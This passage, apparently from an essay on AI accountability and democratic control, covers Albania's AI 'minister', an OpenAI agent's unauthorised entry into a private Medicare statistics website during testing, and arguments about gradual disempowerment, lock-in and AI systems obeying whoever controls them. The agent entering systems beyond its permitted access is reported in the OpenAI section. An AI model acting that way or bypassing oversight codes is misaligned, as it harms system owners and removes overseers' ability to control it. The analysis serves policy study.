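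People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this does not mean that 30 per cent of all moderation decisions are wrong. It also does not mean that the platforms corrected most of their mistakes, because someone whose joke is removed may not bother to complain, and a platform can reverse a decision after everyone has stopped reading the discussion.

If one in ten of the residents refused by the town's checker each day appealed, the town would get about 110 appeals a day, and seven full-time reviewers could give each one 20 minutes. The town would also need to let people appeal approvals that threaten them. Similarly, the Digital Services Act lets a person who reports a post complain if the platform leaves it up. The woman with a film made about her could use such a right only if she learned about the film in time.

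### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI called Diella the title of minister, a place in his cabinet and a role in buying goods and services for the state. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. Its recorded speech to parliament promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption.

A year later, nobody had clear legal responsibility for Diella's decisions, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development. Even an incorruptible AI minister would be little use if the people who controlled it were corrupt. Prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, over claims that officials had rigged contracts for bribes. They had charged AKSHI's director, but there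 was no sign that anyone had used Diella in the alleged scheme.

Thirty-nine opposition politicians asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment, and the court refused on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports the court's holding that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. But the court also found that it could not review the decrees in this kind of case. Its full reasons followed in November. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's description of Diella as a program without legal capacity, which means the constitutional rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. Two dissenting judges would have annulled the decrees.

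The ruling means that Diella cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense. It doesn't identify which official would answer for a bad contract, though the prime minister seems most likely because the court found that the decrees affect him.

The plans have also become more modest. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes AI that would analyse risks, prepare documents and manage a file on each business. Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promises that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. An undated notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publique, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, sets a target of autumn the following year for bringing AI into procurement. Manual checks would give bidders an explanation, but bidders would still need someone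 who could hear their complaints and cancel a contract.

### OpenAI before the Australian parliament

OpenAI had to explain itself in Sydney on 6 October 2026 after one of its agents entered a private part of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The breach happened in June, while the company was testing an unreleased model. OpenAI said it was accidental and exposed no personal health records.

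According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, the agent got in on 18 June, and OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. OpenAI emailed a publicly listed address. Without that email, the government might never have discovered the breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

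OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee of 12. When members asked why he had not contacted ministers at once, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

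| Element | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI accepted responsibility and sent a senior executive | Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear |
| Forum | A parliamentary committee questioned the company in public | The government depended on OpenAI to learn of the breach |
| Explanation | Kwon explained the delay and the new precautions | The government did not publish the findings of its own review |
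| Judgement | The chair used the words "utterly unacceptable" | No court or regulator had ruled on OpenAI's conduct |
| Consequence | Bad publicity and a public apology | A fine, a prosecution or any other legal penalty |

The hearing was therefore more than a public relations exercise, but it fell short of full accountability. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported. By November, the police had not opened an investigation. They told parliament that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government owned the website, so it could presumably have reported one itself.

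On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the government's review and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. He plans to introduce the law next year, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese spoke of mandatory reporting, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider" it. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system.

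HeadTopics expects companies that report promptly to get some protection from penalties. This would give them a reason to tell the government about breaches it could not find on its own. But if the protection were too generous, a company could avoid punishment for repeated carelessness by reporting on time.

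## How public control could fade while its institutions remain

The Australian government can threaten OpenAI with penalties because the company wants Australian customers. Public control usually depends on people being able to make those in power lose something they want. If people could no longer do that, a society might keep its elections, courts and parliamentary hearings but have less and less say over what happened.

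### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI or person planning it. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI that can do the work removes that need.
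3. Competition rewards companies and states that rely on people less.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, in culture and in the state reinforce one another.

They conclude that people could permanently lose the power to shape their future, even if every AI followed its own instructions correctly.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that depending on people makes institutions serve them. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. *Rentier states*, which live off income such as oil revenue, need less tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. This evidence is only suggestive, because governments had other motives too. Agustina Paglayan, whose research Kulveit and colleagues cite, found that governments often expanded schooling after civil conflict to teach obedience. But a government that wants obedience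 still needs something from its people.

The economy now depends heavily on people as workers and consumers. American workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did nearly all the work, people would need another source of income, such as shares or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative* disempowerment when people live well but direct a shrinking part of the economy, and *absolute* disempowerment when they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

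Competition might lead people to give up so much control. A company whose staff check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide immediately, and a state may fear falling behind a more automated rival. Individuals also lose leverage. For example, once a central office has copied a chef's know-how, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to allow, she can no longer bargain by threatening to take it elsewhere. Competitive pressure would be weaker in a town with only one managing system, which could keep people involved without falling behind a rival but would have little reason to.

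Suppose the town's operator spends some of its profits on films that praise automatic approval. Residents then elect councillors who cut inspections, and profits rise again. Tobacco companies similarly used their money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes. A remedy can also shift the problem from the operator to the council. If the council taxes the operator and pays every resident an income, residents come to depend on a council that no longer depends on their taxes.

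*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts like this one for assuming that technology will progress without interruption. A war, a financial crash or a ban could interrupt it, which is a good reason not to treat the argument as a forecast. But the argument requires only that AI becomes able to do most work and stays in use, even if progress later stops.

### What the town's residents could withhold

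Suppose the town still holds free elections, but the managing system does nearly all the work and the council gets most of its money from a tax on the operator.

| What residents withhold | Effect in a town today | Effect in the automated town |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Hospitals and building sites stop | The machines carry on |
| Taxes | The council runs short of money | The council still has the operator's tax |
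| Custom | A shop loses sales to its rivals | The operator has no rivals |
| Obedience, as police or officials | Nobody carries out an unlawful order | Machines may carry it out |
| Votes | The mayor loses office | The mayor loses office, if the machines obey her successor |

When a mayor loses an election today, the clerks and police start taking instructions from her successor, and many would refuse to help her stay in office. In the automated town, votes still matter, but the result has practical effect only if the managing system takes instructions from the winner.

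Residents might still have paid jobs. Goldstein and Salib point out that even an AI that is better at everything can't do everything at once, so it may be worth leaving some tasks to people, perhaps at high wages. But a worker's bargaining power depends on how much damage she can do by stopping work. A strike by the town's piano teachers would cancel lessons but wouldn't shut off the heating. The residents' best remaining ally might be a national government that could overrule the operator, provided it didn't depend on the same machines.

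### How many supporters a leader needs

*Selectorate theory*, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, helps explain why this matters. It assumes that leaders want to stay in power. The *selectorate* is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the group of supporters the leader needs to stay in power.

Suppose the mayor has $1,000,000 to spend. She can divide it among the supporters she needs, or spend it on a lake cleanup worth $50 to each of the 100,000 residents.

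| Supporters she needs | Private gift to each | Value of the clean lake to each | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $50 | Gives gifts |
| 20,000 | $50 | $50 | Either |
| 50,000 | $20 | $50 | Cleans the lake |

In every row, the clean lake is worth $5 million to the town. A mayor who needs only 100 supporters gives up the clean lake so that those supporters can share $1 million. She needn't be greedier than the mayor who cleans the lake. They choose differently because they need different numbers of supporters.

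A larger selectorate makes a leader's supporters more loyal. If a new mayor would pick her 100 supporters at random from all 100,000 residents, a supporter who deserts the old mayor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked. He would be giving up a $10,000 gift for one worth $10 on average, so he stays loyal.

Selectorate theory is reassuring about AGI only as long as election results bind the people in office. AGI does not change the number of votes a mayor needs to win an election, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why the incentive to provide public goods should weaken. But a mayor can also try to stay in power by ignoring the result, and that takes supporters too. Suppose she would need 600 police officers, officials and technicians to do it today, but once machines do those jobs, she would need only the five people who can change the managing system's instructions. If she had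 $1 million to offer, she could split it among 600 people for about $1,670 each, and any of them might expose her, or among five people for $200,000 each.

### Whether democracy would protect itself

In August 2026, Goldstein and Salib defended markets and democracy against several predictions of this kind. One of their arguments, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, is that democracy lets the rich make a promise the poor can believe. Suppose the poor have a real chance of a successful revolt in only one year out of five. The rich offer each of them $100 that year and nothing in the other four, an average of $20 a year. If the poor expect to gain more than that from a revolt, they will revolt while they can. The rich would rather promise to pay every year, but nobody believes them. Giving everyone the vote makes the promise believable, because voters then set the taxes and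 only broad consent or a coup can take the vote away.

This assumes that the poor can sometimes revolt. If machines made revolt permanently hopeless, the rich would have no reason to make the promise, and nobody could stop a coup that broke it. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this problem and offer two replies. New technology might give ordinary people access to powerful weapons, so leaders would have more reason to fear them. AI agents might also have goals of their own, and leaders would have to bargain with them. Neither reply is very reassuring, because people who could threaten leaders only by starting an epidemic would endanger their neighbours and give the state an excuse to watch everyone, and AI agents could win concessions only for themselves.

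Another argument is that democracy corrects mistakes. Voters can see when things are going badly and dismiss whoever is in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. Losers accept the result because they may win next time, so every policy stays provisional. This is an excellent reason for residents to want elections, especially when nobody knows where AGI will lead, but it doesn't give a mayor who can safely ignore elections a reason to hold them. Voters also have to notice that things are going badly, which is harder if the managing system supplies most of the evidence.

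Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it lets people with different morals compromise, and they expect this to matter more as conflict becomes more destructive. The argument works well for groups that can hurt one another, such as two AI companies of similar strength. A group that controls all the machines has much less reason to compromise with one that controls none. Rights could protect the weaker group if a court could make the machines comply with them.

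Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx. Marx saw real trends in early industrial society, such as pressure on wages and the growing concentration of capital, and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his day, democracies created welfare states, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. They think Marx projected the trends forward without allowing for how institutions would respond.

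That is a useful warning against extrapolation, but the factories of Marx's time could not run without workers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that advanced economies built welfare states to counter the threat of socialist revolution. If he is right, the response Marx failed to predict depended on workers' power, which AGI might remove. Goldstein and Salib's claim that inequality is lower now than in Marx's time is also disputable for America. According to Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, wealth at the top is far more concentrated there than it was in the late nineteenth century.

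Goldstein and Salib also reply to Kulveit and colleagues that if voters tax AI profits and share the money out, people remain the main customers and businesses still have to make what people want. They also reject the comparison with rentier states, because the economist Hazem Beblawi used that term for countries living on income from abroad that a few people can collect. A state that taxed AIs owned by its citizens would still need those citizens, who could refuse to pay or stop production. If a single private company owned all the AIs, a majority could vote to tax it heavily or take it over.

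How far this applies to the town depends on who owns the managing system. Residents who owned the machines and could switch them off would have a new way to strike. A council that owned them would be much more like a Gulf oil state, and Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy might work very differently if a government owned one dominant AGI. If a company owned them, a vote to take over the company would succeed only if the machines obeyed the council. Norway, Goldstein and Salib's example of a responsive government with great oil wealth, was a democracy long before it found oil, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work.

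Their replies therefore show that people would not automatically lose their bargaining power, but not that democracy could survive if they did. Residents have that power today, and the logic of commitment suggests using it early to create institutions that would be hard to abolish later.

### Lock-in

Residents who wait too long might face *lock-in*, a state of affairs they can no longer change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI could make lock-in possible for the first time. Human rulers die and their successors may have different goals, but AGI systems could preserve a set of goals and enforce it indefinitely.

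Their argument assumes a dominant institution whose military and economic power nobody can challenge. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, divided powers and individual rights exist to stop one from forming. They also doubt that groups with different values would agree to create one. Their reply is strong for the world as a whole but weaker for a town that has already put every workshop, builder and studio under one managing system, because residents could create a dominant institution there simply by choosing the most convenient supplier.

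### Voters that anyone can copy

Goldstein and Salib worry that AI voters would be cheap to make and easy to tune to their maker's opinions. If running a copy on election day cost $10 and every copy had a vote, somebody could outvote all 100,000 human residents for about $1 million. In terms of selectorate theory, the mayor would then need only one supporter, the owner of the computers.

One proposal is to deny the vote to AIs that serve particular people, because those votes would only duplicate their owners'. For AIs with goals of their own, the law could limit copying, require copies to differ in their political views, or cap the AIs' share of the vote. A cap would still leave them considerable power. If AIs held 10 per cent of the vote, a candidate they all backed could win with just over 44 per cent of the human vote.

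The town could start with the simpler rule of letting only humans vote. That rule might be unjust if some AIs turned out to have interests that matter morally, a possibility Goldstein and Salib leave open. They would put most rules of this kind in the constitution, so that a majority made up of AI copies couldn't repeal them.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

Giving people more power can also be risky. Bullock and colleagues use Acemoglu and Robinson's image of a *narrow corridor*, in which the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. AGI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the state enormous powers of surveillance and control, or by giving companies and private groups so much capability that the state could no longer govern them.

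Bullock and colleagues look for these dangers in officials' individual decisions, in the structure of agencies and in the ways voters influence government. An AGI that read every complaint could help the council fix what annoys people, but it could also identify people for the council to watch. If each of the 100,000 residents owned a workshop that could make any organism, the council would not be too powerful, but nobody could enforce the town's ban on organisms that spread.

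Carvalho focuses on a *tail risk*, an outcome that may be unlikely but would be terrible. He describes three ways AI's political effects could grow. The leading AI companies could absorb industries such as energy and transport, then punish a country by cutting off its access. Their owners would then have a power like the strike, which workers would have lost. Elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have no reason to pay for schools or a basic income. And people who couldn't compete with AI might stop learning skills, making it even more attractive to replace them.

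Only the first of these depends on the leading companies keeping well ahead of their rivals. The closest precedent Carvalho gives is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. His essay explains how a disaster might unfold but does not claim that one will, so it is a better argument for precautions than for confident predictions. He proposes competition policy and changes to political institutions.

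### Inequality, democracy and superintelligence

In late 2026, writers still disagreed about whether inequality or democracy would give way. In *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) argues that voters put up with inequality because it brings economic growth. Low taxes on capital encourage investment, while pensions and mortgage subsidies give ordinary people a share of the gains. Once artificial superintelligence (ASI) did all the work and allocated all the capital, inequality would no longer bring growth, and people would vote against it. A society could therefore have only two of inequality, democracy and ASI.

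This reasoning suggests that the combination is unstable, but not which part would disappear. Rafizadeh, in *Will AI increase or ease inequality?*, expects inequality to ease because millions of people can vote, protest and threaten unrest. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives reason to doubt this, arguing that AI able to replace human labour leaves the powerful with less incentive to care about people. Michael Dickens, in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, expects democracy to end because whoever controls a superintelligence, even one built by a democracy, could defeat any opposition.

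Krugman believes AI would probably have done limited harm in the America of the 1950s, which had steep taxes on the rich and strict competition law. He thinks today's oligarchy will magnify the harm unless AI itself provokes a backlash. On his view, what voters do before superintelligence arrives could matter more than their anger afterwards.

### AI for courts, legislatures and citizens

A safeguard against these dangers should increase the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs, or give residents something they can withhold. Fisher argues that new laws alone could not control a government powered by superintelligence, and wants legislatures and courts to have their own AI. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens' AI agents checking politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements, though he also describes a future of surveillance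 like that in George Orwell's *1984*.

Such tools would help residents notice abuse, but not necessarily stop it. A court's AI might prove within an hour that the mayor had lost the election, but the machines might still obey her. The town could therefore require codes from 60 of 100 residents chosen by lot, as well as authorisation from the council and a court, for any change to the managing system's basic instructions. A mayor would then have to win over far more than five people. Legitimate changes would take longer, and the protection would fail if anyone, or the managing system itself, could bypass the codes.

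### Dividing the ownership of machines

In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) considers giving everyone a personal AI through a gradual process that keeps power balanced. He raises the objections that liberalism protects only those inside it and that spreading AI widely makes catastrophes from competition more likely. He would prefer to pause the development of the most advanced AI, and treats giving everyone a personal AI as a fallback if no pause happens.

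Countries may balance one another in a similar way. Basu points out in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them. But a balance that protects two governments from each other does little for a citizen who has no machines of her own.

*The blind spot in AI distribution debates* warns that people could keep an income and still lose the ability to start projects and make things without permission from a few large institutions. It suggests that everyone may need access to AI, computing power and perhaps some robotic production, as well as money. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) judges eleven economic policies partly by whether they leave people with agency and democratic power, which is a better test than income alone.

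Suppose a town's production were divided equally among 100 cooperatives of 1,000 residents, each owning a workshop with its own generator and a switch that the council couldn't override. If 40 cooperatives shut down their workshops in protest, the town would lose 40 per cent of its production. Residents who received dividends but didn't control a switch couldn't stop production this way. The town could still require a licence to make living organisms, so that dividing the workshops didn't give more people the means to start an epidemic.

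Even real ownership may not last. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also warn that any limit on AI means giving up some of its benefits, so people have a reason to evade the limit, and countries that adopt it alone are at a disadvantage. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps and think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

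### Powers that expire

A town could also grant powers for a fixed period, after which they end unless the council renews them. Forethought's proposed coalition of governments would expire this way. Suppose a council of nine splits four to four, with one member abstaining, over whether the operator should keep its right to approve new medicines. If the right was granted for a fixed period, it would end when that period ran out, because renewal takes a majority, whereas a permanent right would continue until a majority repealed it.

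Britain has placed a similar limit on its army for centuries. The Bill of Rights of 1689 banned a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament still has to pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years. Without one, commanders would lose their legal powers to enforce discipline. But renewal can become a formality, and the arrangement began when kings needed Parliament's money to pay soldiers. A managing system that needed nothing from the council could keep operating after its authority had lapsed.

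The operator's authority would therefore have to expire technically as well as legally. The machines would stop accepting its instructions on the agreed date unless the council and the court entered new codes. An operator could try to force a renewal by threatening to leave residents without heating in winter. To prevent this, the machines should keep providing heat, food and medicine under the old settings after the authority lapses, and reject only instructions for new kinds of work. Residents' rights should have no expiry date, because otherwise a council could end them by failing to meet to renew them.
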